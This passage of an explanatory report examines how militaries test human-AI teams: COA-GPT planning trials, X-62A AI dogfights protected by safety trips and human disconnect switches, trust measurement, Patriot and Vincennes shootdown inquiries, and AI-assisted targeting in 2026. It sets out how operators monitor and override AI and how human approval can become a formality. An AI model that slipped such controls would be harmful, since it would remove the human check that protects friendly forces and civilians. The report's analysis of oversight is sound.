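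Despite these problems, the figures are still good evidence that software can generate plausible plans much faster than people can. Claude spoke openly about the bad options in DASH 2, and Ohlund volunteered most of the caveats about DASH 3. But the figures are poor evidence of how much better a trained crew would perform with the software, because the Air Force has not published that comparison in a form others can check.

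### COA-GPT and Army planners

COA-GPT, the US Army's planning assistant, uses a language model to generate and compare courses of action. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT's part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory had worked on the platform for more than four years and tried it regularly with soldiers.

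Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major difficulty when soldiers and systems are dispersed. COA-GPT lets leaders direct the AI by drawing on a shared map, among other methods. Testers could measure how well this works by having one officer draw an intention on the map, then asking the AI and a second officer to explain the drawing. The second officer's mistakes would be a baseline for the AI's, since people also misread arrows on maps.

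The Army says that the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Its article doesn't give the number of planners who used the platform, compare them with planners who worked without it, or include scores for their plans. DASH 2 also showed why planning takes longer than generating a plan. A staff still has to read the AI's options, find the weak points, argue about them and brief the commander, and officers who skip those steps may understand the plan less well when the enemy disrupts it.

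A better trial would give the same missions to several planning staffs, some with COA-GPT and some without. Officers would score the plans without knowing which staffs had used it. The staffs would then carry out their plans against a human opponent, with a disruption halfway through. This could show whether staffs with the AI plan faster but adapt more slowly, which the Army would want to know before changing how its planners work.

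Marathe says that researchers can swap COA-GPT's components without rebuilding the whole system, so they could compare two AI models in such experiments while keeping the map, display and soldiers the same. The laboratory also intends to study how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need most.

### Preparing people for an AI teammate

Training affects the results of all these experiments. The DASH operators used tools that were at most a few weeks old, so the Air Force saw how people perform with an unfamiliar AI. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compares ways to familiarize people with an AI teammate. Sixty participants worked with an AI in a fast-moving simulated surveillance mission. Some first read documentation about the AI, some trained alongside it, and others had no preparation.

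Reading documentation about the AI and training with it both helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. The most valuable information was how the AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than its human partner. People who had read the documentation adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but they also became cautious, which kept them from high scores. Those who had trained with the AI worked out much of the same information. They took more risks and experimented more with ways of controlling the AI, though they felt they understood less about how it worked.

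Each person received only one kind of preparation, so practice under one condition could not affect results under another. The group with no preparation provides a proper baseline, which many of the military trials lack. The researchers recommended combining documentation, structured training and free exploration. For a pilot new to the Fury, this might mean a briefing on when the software takes detours, some set exercises, and an hour in the simulator to try odd directives.

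Whether caution is a fault depends on the mission, since a surveillance game may reward risks that would lose a squadron an aircraft. Either way, testers should notice that two groups with the same AI and task behaved differently because of what they had read or done beforehand.

### Injecting failures on purpose

The published accounts of the Army formation and the DASH series describe no deliberate AI failures. DASH 2 produced many real ones, but real errors occur at random, so different crews see different ones. Testers who inject failures can give every crew the same problem at a comparable moment.

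*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI suggested trajectories and sometimes made errors by design. Some participants only looked at the AI's suggestion and the numbers that described its merits. Others had to interact with those numbers, which forced them to process each source of information. The second group understood the situation better and performed better, but had a worse user experience. Designers relying on a satisfaction survey might therefore have removed the required interaction, even though it helped.

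The researchers acknowledge that the task was simple and that they made the AI's errors detectable by novices. All the errors were risky suggestions, so participants never had to catch one that was too cautious. Catching errors like these is probably easier than spotting the infrared weapon in cloudy weather. Injected failures should therefore resemble those the system actually makes, and the DASH 2 records would be a good source of examples.

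Testers also have to decide where to put the error. If they replace the AI's recommendation on the screen, its explanation may still describe the original choice, and an alert operator will notice the contradiction. Corrupting an input is more realistic. For example, testers could remove the cloud from the weather report that the AI receives but leave it in the operator's briefing. The AI would then choose the infrared weapon for reasons that seemed sound, and explain them convincingly.

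The Air Force's method of announcing weather by hand is less suitable for testing how operators handle AI failures. Testers can hand a crew a card about a closed airfield to see how well they replan, but if a card informed the crew that their AI had failed, they would not have to notice the failure themselves, which is often the hardest part. The failure has to happen inside the simulation, without an announcement, and testers should record when the operator first suspects a problem, what the operator does about it and whether the mission recovers.

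Simulated missions should include correct AI recommendations that look wrong, such as a long route around a radar that the operator can't see, so that an operator who rejects every unusual recommendation doesn't get a perfect score.

The first AI failure a crew encounters is especially valuable to testers, because later failures won't surprise the crew in the same way. The sample size for surprise failures is therefore the number of crews, however many missions each one flies. If 12 of 20 crews catch their first failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Testers can still use later failures to study how crews recover and whether they go back to relying on the AI when it is right.

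## Flight and field tests

In a simulator, testers can inject only the failures they have thought of. A real aircraft adds noisy sensors, late messages, and a crew who may be tired or airsick, but testers can fly far fewer trials and have to keep everyone safe. The longest-running US example uses a modified F-16 called the X-62A. Most of its published flights tested whether AI could fly safely, and only a few related experiments looked at how pilots behave while AI is flying.

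### From simulated dogfights to an F-16

The AlphaDogfight Trials were part of a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). According to MeriTalk (2021), Timothy Grayson of DARPA said its purpose was to work out which tasks people do best, which computers do best, and how to turn the two into a team.

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, has two seats and can imitate the handling of other aircraft. ACE's developers called their trained programs "agents". An agent went through roughly five stages:

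1. Training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league of improving opponents, much as AlphaStar did.
2. Pass marks. Before live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of fights that it began on the attack, and to lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.
3. Ground tests. Engineers ran the agent on real aircraft hardware.
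4. Flights against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, reports 12 flights in December 2022. Some carried ACE's dogfighting agents and others carried the laboratory's own agents for longer-range combat.
5. Flights against a crewed F-16, in September 2023. Testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

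The two pass marks in the second stage concern only the AI, so an agent could meet both and still be impossible for a pilot to work with.

### Flight limits in place of proof

None of these stages proved that an agent was safe. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. He told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that these algorithms are hard to scrutinise and could produce completely different outcomes when asked to do the same thing twice.

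The school therefore relied on protecting the aircraft from the agent. The X-62A already had a system of "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s for other experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, who can also disconnect the AI at any time.

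Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He said every test flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The risk could stay low with what he called "completely unproven robots" because the safety case depended on the trips, not on the agent.

Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies it to a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation, with separate software to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a boundary.

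The ACE team also required agents to obey training rules that human pilots follow. Shield AI's agents had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other jets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) also lists rules on weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The Department of Defense said that the team developed tests of compliance with these rules because formal methods for verifying such software did not yet exist.

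Since the trips did not depend on the agent, engineers could change the agent quickly. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), they uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent during flight. SpaceWar names four developers whose algorithms flew on the aircraft. Changing the software this often was a good way to improve it, but it means the 21 flights can't count as 21 trials of one system.

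The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but officials have not said how many dogfights there were. Even if all 21 flights had included one and the software had never changed, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 14% of flights (3 ÷ 21). Interventions here include only the pilots' use of the switch, not the automatic trips.

A collaborative combat aircraft such as the Fury has no safety pilot, and its operator sits in another aircraft with other work to do. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two jets' closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that people could supervise AI in such a fight but would lose if they tried to intervene. If he is right, the operator's useful decisions come before the fight, and a team test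 would have to examine whether the operator lets the AI start it and with what limits.

### Results that officials did not release

Officials refused to give the win-loss record of the 2023 dogfights, citing national security. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that asking who won missed the point, because the main purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. But after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, Kendall said the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say how they had structured it, or whether he meant flights or simulations, so his remark doesn't establish the 2023 results.

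DARPA acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in the first flights but did not specify them. In one example from Shield AI, pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. The debriefs also covered whether pilots could anticipate and understand the agent's decisions, which is close to the predictability a teammate needs, but Shield AI doesn't report their answers.

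In these flights, the AI flew against a human pilot in another F-16, and the people aboard the X-62A were there for safety. Hefron described a dogfight in which a human and an AI pilot fight on the same side as a milestone that had not been reached by April 2024. DARPA says combat manoeuvres continued that year.

### Measuring trust in the cockpit

ACE's officials and researchers used "trust" in two ways. Valpiani used it to describe an agent that achieved its objectives while complying with the norms of safe flying. Other researchers measured how much pilots trusted the agent, because a pilot who keeps watching a safe autopilot has less attention for the battle.

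Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots in live flight. The pilots did a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Across nine combat scenarios, the researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload. The researchers checked these measures against conventional trust questionnaires.

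The measures could track trust during the fight, which a questionnaire after landing can't do. But Highland and colleagues had not yet worked out whether the trust was appropriate. For example, spending only 10% of a fight checking the AI is sensible if the AI almost never errs, but dangerous if it often misjudges its height. *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA was also interested in a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled per disengagement. This measure has the same weakness, because a pilot may disengage an AI that was doing well, or fail to disengage one that wasn't.

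Researchers need a second measurement to judge whether a pilot's trust is appropriate. ACE slides published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, propose a third party's rating of the autonomy, based on its earlier performance in similar situations. Comparing the two is the right approach, but it is hard when thousands of lines of code change between flights, because the earlier performance belongs to a different version. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the first phase of the work measured and modelled trust, and left calibrating it for later. According to Defence Connect, the Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" in simulators in early 2023 and planned X-62A flights to calibrate trust later that year. The official accounts of ACE from April 2024 include no results from such flights.

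The most useful comparison came later, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). Pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres with and without a system that helped them decide where to look. With the system, they performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. This is evidence about people working alongside AI under real g-forces, but the agents were only simulated to be in control of the aircraft. The higher trust is desirable only if a real agent would be reliable enough to justify it, so the next experiment should include agents that make mistakes.

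Workload also varies within a fight. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, set out to find which phases raise workload, looking at factors such as the distance between the aircraft. A pilot with plenty of spare attention at five miles may have none at half a mile, so an average over the whole fight could hide periods when the pilot isn't monitoring the AI.

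Measuring behaviour is worth the effort. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 17 military aviators work with automation in a simulated multitasking exercise and found that their self-reported trust was not enough to predict how much they used the automation.

### What real sensors and real operators add

ACE left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Two later projects at the Test Pilot School added some of these missing elements.

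In Have Remy, students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. They used domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics and conditions so widely that the real world should fall within the range. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents, and the best moved from simple simulators to detailed ones. At least five reached the final phase, which consisted of about six live flights in autumn 2025. According to Aerospace America, the crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew until it dodged a simulated missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

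The participants all said that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. They did not aim to measure how often agents survived, because no aircraft could have escaped in some of the scenarios. A stronger test of transfer would have set a limit in advance on, for example, how far the real flight path could differ from the simulated one.

In HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. The agent locked onto the targets itself, which human operators had done in the earlier dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 completed intercepts in eight flights, but not how many the agent attempted. If it attempted only those 27, its true failure rate is probably below about 11%, but if it attempted 40, it failed about a third of the time. According to *AI Agent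 Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors*, the project's stated objective was to demonstrate that the aircraft could use real sensor data to inform the AI's behaviour, and one good intercept would nearly have met it.

Flight tests can also expose faults that arise only when software and operator are combined. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor whose agent received the time since the engagement began as one input. In simulation, this time started at zero and stayed small. During flight tests, the agent ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time therefore grew far beyond the values used in training, and the agent behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had not been useful anyway. The operator had used the switch correctly, and a simulated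 test without an operator would not have revealed the problem.

Flight tests also add delay. If a radio link delays a command by one second, an aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour travels about 730 feet before the command arrives. The pilot may then correct a movement that the aircraft has already finished.

Flying also affects the body. First Lieutenant James Wang, who flew in Have Remy, called one flight "extremely nauseating". A pilot who can easily read a planning display in a simulator may struggle to read it while an agent maneuvers the jet sharply. Testers could study fatigue by giving pilots the same task early and late in a long flight.

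A live trial doesn't reproduce every danger. Trusting the AI is less risky for a participant who knows that a safety pilot will take over. In the University of Iowa's L-29 jet, which ACE used for trust research, a safety pilot carried out the AI's control inputs by hand. The pilots being studied may have relied on the safety pilot as much as on the AI.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

In the next trials, the operator and the AI were in separate places. In one, a pilot in an F-35 cockpit used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet standing in for a collaborative combat aircraft. The flight lasted 3.5 hours, with commands sent over beyond-line-of-sight links. According to Airforce Technology, the F-35 stayed on the ground, so the pilot did not have to fly it while commanding the MQ-20.

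The US Navy tried a less interactive arrangement in September 2026, at its Gray Flag exercise in California. Ceder (2026) reports that staff assembled a mission plan setting out what an MQ-20 should do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched it being carried out. In Hughes and Habli's terms, this is sequential work, whereas the F-35 pilot's real-time commands made reciprocal work possible. The Navy's programme manager said the new planning feature could reduce the burden on operators, but Ceder reports no workload measurements.

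Both events were demonstrations, as was the F-22 flight with the Fury in October. They showed that equipment from several organisations could exchange commands. That is a real achievement, because a team must be able to connect before anything else about it is worth measuring. MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues (2023) noted in *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem* that even the F-22 and F-35 couldn't communicate with each other because their data links were incompatible.

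A test would need a pass mark and a comparison. For the F-35 trial, testers might have required the MQ-20 to carry out 95% of commands as the pilot intended, with no pilot taking more than 10 seconds to notice a failure. They could have repeated the commands with the pilot also flying a simulated F-35, to see how much performance dropped. They would also have to report failed commands, which accounts of demonstrations often leave out.

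The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit is beginning to give collaborative combat aircraft to operators, according to War on the Rocks. These operators should resemble typical users more than test pilots do, although people who join an experimental unit may be keener on the technology than members of an ordinary squadron. They will also need to know what to do when the aircraft behave unexpectedly.

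### Correct but unexpected

The War on the Rocks article is by a test pilot who has flown with these aircraft's autonomy software. The pilot was trained to stop when a machine did something surprising and to assume it had malfunctioned. The pilot thinks this is the wrong rule for an agent, because part of an agent's value is that it finds solutions its operator did not foresee. Its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected", and operators who reject everything they don't understand will lose the benefit of those solutions.

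If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a person would probably fly along the new boundary, while an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. To go left, one agent in Have Remy banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The small interceptor constantly swung its nose from side to side, even in level flight. Its developers suspected that the swinging might widen its field of view and help it find a lost target again.

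These cases show that an odd manoeuvre may have a purpose, but they don't show that the manoeuvre was a good choice. The explanation for the swinging is only a hypothesis, and nobody has published evidence that the outside turn worked better than an ordinary one.

The pilot's experience also supports stopping. On the software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent had only to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. Nobody could have known at that moment whether the agent's next turn would be a good one or a dangerous one. Flight testers reduce such risks by expanding the "envelope" of safe performance step by step, a lesson that a 2023 opinion piece in Breaking Defense drew from 120 years of military flight testing.

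Whether to stop depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that a surprise is dangerous, L the loss if the operator lets a dangerous one continue, and C the loss from stopping a sound one. Stopping is better on average when:

q > C ÷ (C + L)

The numbers here are invented. In a test, stopping means repeating one run, so C is 1, and a collision might be 1,000 times worse. The test pilot should stop if the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. In combat, stopping might leave a friendly aircraft undefended. If that raises C to 100, the threshold rises to about 9%. At a 2% chance of danger, a test pilot should stop, but a combat pilot should let the agent continue. This assumes that stopping is safe, which may not be true halfway through a violent manoeuvre.

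The formula fits the pilot's proposal for an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft with the same software. The manual would express risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare. It would also classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, not for a person. For example, an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in a differently shaped area. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that AI agents at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida follow a syllabus much like that of human F-16 students. This training calls for caution because a human student who passes the early lessons has usually shown some general judgement, while an agent may have shown only that it can do those lessons.

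Estimating q is difficult because testers who stop every surprise never find out which ones would have ended well. The X-62A partly solves this because its safety trips activate when a limit is reached, not whenever the agent does something unexpected. An agent could do something very strange as long as it kept enough height, speed and distance from other aircraft, so the crew in Have Remy could watch the outside turn develop. Testers could give agents this freedom first in empty airspace. When they have to stop an agent, they could replay the situation in a simulator and let it finish.

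Limits don't help with a manoeuvre that is safe but tactically foolish, so testers also have to measure the operator's judgement, which they can do in simulated missions.

### A breaching trial at Fort Bragg

Ground forces have similar problems in more cluttered surroundings. In Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, soldiers tested how uncrewed systems could help troops get through obstacles with less danger. Military Times reports that soldiers flew Bumblebee V2 drones and planned their routes. The trial also included autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms and mine detection. A counter-drone turret needed a person's authorisation before it could act.

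Testing all these machines together on one obstacle can reveal conflicts that separate trials would miss, such as a truck arriving before the drones finish searching for mines. Ordinary soldiers also operated some of the equipment, and their feedback is likely to help identify awkward controls and missing information quickly. But Military Times reports no pass mark and no comparison with soldiers who breached the obstacle in the usual way.

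The US Army could make that comparison by having several units breach the same obstacle with and without the machines. Testers would record how long each breach took, how many minutes soldiers spent exposed, and how many people it took to run the equipment. An opposing force would jam the radios in some runs. The Army has chosen four companies to build breaching prototypes that must work under enemy observation and fire, and it plans to assess a unit in early 2027.

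### Why there are so few live trials

Flight tests require aircraft, fuel, safety crews and airspace, and testers have to set up again for every pass. HAVE HEAT averaged about 3.4 completed intercepts per flight. At that rate, the 196 trials in the earlier sample-size example would take about 58 flights for each version.

Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a flight test squadron at Edwards, told Prince that skipping tests would shift all the risk to operational crews and that endless testing would never deliver anything. Testers can get more from each flight by using it to check the simulator. They can fly a sample of the simulated missions, compare the results, and rely on the simulator only where it matches the flights. The comparison has to include how people behave, because a simulator that predicts the Fury's path to within 50 feet may still be wrong about how soon a frightened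 pilot cancels the search.

Aircraft in service could provide more evidence if they recorded more data. MacAllister and colleagues want detailed data from every aircraft. They explain that forces normally collect it only from aircraft in developmental and operational tests. Other aircraft record small subsets, usually too little to diagnose a fault, let alone improve the software. For human-AI teams, the records would also have to cover the operator.

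## Operational use and accident investigations

Routine flights leave few records of how operator and machine worked together, but a fatal accident usually leads to an inquiry that tries to reconstruct this. The best-known inquiries concern air-defence systems, which have recommended or made decisions to fire for decades. These older systems followed rules that engineers had written, rather than learning by playing games. But their crews, like many future operators of newer AI, had to watch a fast system that was usually right and stop it when it was wrong.

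### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot system finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

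The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and a wrong classification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each engagement themselves, so crews relied on the Patriot system's automatic mode. The Army concluded that automatic mode worked, and later reduced its crews' experience and training. That conclusion relied on observers who mistook explosions in the sky for hits, when many interceptors had exploded without destroying a Scud. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, says in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported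 between two and four interceptions out of 44.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which reconstructed the events as follows:

1. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base and followed the published speeds and heights. Its route might have been different if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.
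2. As it descended, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.
3. Patriot sent an identification signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal.
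4. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide.
5. The crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery.
6. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The British summary doesn't specify the firing mode. Hawley attributes both of the war's shootdowns partly to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

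The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the system would have reclassified it once its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, this crew was fully trained, though its training had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew could have received full marks in a test that checked only whether it followed procedure.

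US investigators put more weight on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the existing rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The longer list is more useful to testers because it suggests trials in which the transponder, the link to headquarters and the classification all fail together. A crew that can handle one of these problems may not be able to handle all three within a minute.

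### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", so people had a second look at each target. Hawley explains how this arrangement failed on 2 April:

1. Radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare.
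3. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switched on its own seeker as it approached. There was no missile to find, but it found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would not have fired anything.

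The standby rule had in effect created a new test article. The radar, software and people were unchanged, but an order to get ready was now an order to fire. One rehearsal with a false track might have exposed the problem. Commanders had only about ten days between the two shootdowns, in the middle of an invasion, so it's understandable if nobody thought a change in procedure needed testing.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The evidence that the target was not a missile stands out to investigators who know it was an F-18, but the director had only moments to find that evidence among everything else on his screens.

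The US Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war.

### What earlier tests had found

Testers had identified the danger to friendly aircraft. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found very high levels of fratricide, or attacks on one's own side, in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, Patriot would have shot down four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Joint Forces Command spokesperson who confirmed the 2000 and 2002 incidents.

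The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification signal had also performed badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it.

Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that the Patriot programme gave priority to hitting targets. Even so, PAC-3 interceptors destroyed only two of the five targets assigned to them in four tests in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association.

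Some conditions in Iraq were harder to reproduce on a test range. About 60 Patriot batteries took part, some of them close together. In MIT Technology Review, the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries picked up radar signals from their neighbours and mistook them for targets. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Hawley's account of the interference before the F-18 was lost. Testers with only one battery could not have found such a fault.

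Patriot crews had seen false tracks before anyone died. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that the problem had appeared in a unit in Jordan in the months before the invasion, but operators elsewhere were not warned. During the war, according to CBS News, an Army report noted that Patriot units throughout the region saw nonexistent missiles on their screens. The computers usually corrected these mistakes themselves, which may have made the false tracks easier to ignore.

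### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a low error rate was dangerous. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The table uses hypothetical error rates to show what share of alarms would have been false if Patriot had detected all nine missiles.

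| Friendly flights that Patriot misclassifies | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

An operator who trusted every alarm would usually be right in the last row and usually wrong in the first, even though the software would be at least 99.9% accurate on friendly aircraft in all three rows. To show that the misclassification rate was below 1 in 10,000, testers would have needed about 30,000 friendly flights without an error, which is too many for live testing. But they could have told crews what mix of aircraft and missiles to expect and had them practise with that mix.

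The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements against missiles successful and the ninth probably so. The other two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

Nobody knows how crews using semi-automatic mode would have done in the same war. They might have spared both aircraft but let a missile through to a crowded base. Hawley believes crews need a high level of automation against a large salvo of missiles, because people could not keep up.

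The Army has since added checks on decisions to fire and now teaches crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. In his view, a highly automated system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained.

### The *Vincennes*

In both Patriot shootdowns, people acted on the machine's error, but when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, the data from its Aegis combat system were largely right. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and all 290 people on the airliner died. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, while members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The inquiry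 blamed stress and a tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected.

A test of Aegis alone would not have predicted the *Vincennes* accident. A general instruction to trust or doubt the machine would not protect a force either, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to believe their system and the Patriot crews needed to question theirs. Operators have to be able to tell when their system is likely to be wrong.

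Accidents are also a selected sample. Armed forces investigate shootdowns, but seldom cases where an operator correctly rejected a false track. Investigators can therefore learn how a failure occurred, but not how often operators fail or prevent disasters. Warnings also seem more accurate after an accident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. To judge how much weight such warnings deserve, the Army would also have to count those that did not come true.

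### AI-supported targeting in 2026

AI now helps armed forces choose targets. The War on the Rocks commentary *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* states that the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Palantir built the system, and according to the commentary it ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. That targeting role would be much larger than tagging objects in images, the task Project Maven first became known for.

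Others dispute that AI was involved. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting, but that she needed to know for certain. Mehr is an Iranian agency, so its choice of quotations deserves some caution. There appear to be no reliable public figures for how long officers spent reviewing each AI-generated target, how many targets they approved, or how many were wrong.

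The disagreement matters most for the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Mehr News Agency reports that a US missile killed more than 170 people, most of them schoolgirls. The senator wanted Congress to examine the danger of a school being bombed because an AI "didn't know the difference", because nobody was watching the site, or because the data were ten years old. She did not present these as the causes of the Minab strike.

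Even if Maven proposed many of the war's targets, it may not have proposed the school. If it did, the mistake might have come from old data, the model, or a reviewer who had no time to check. Investigators would have to find out how the site got onto a target list, when someone last verified what it was, and what the approving officer saw. Outsiders may wait a long time for the answers. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot study almost two years after the shootdowns, and the full report was classified.

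At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to a Persian-language article from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked outlet, one witness said that an approval button does not prove effective control. If systems produce recommendations faster than an operator can assess them, approval may become a formality, especially for someone working with several systems at once.

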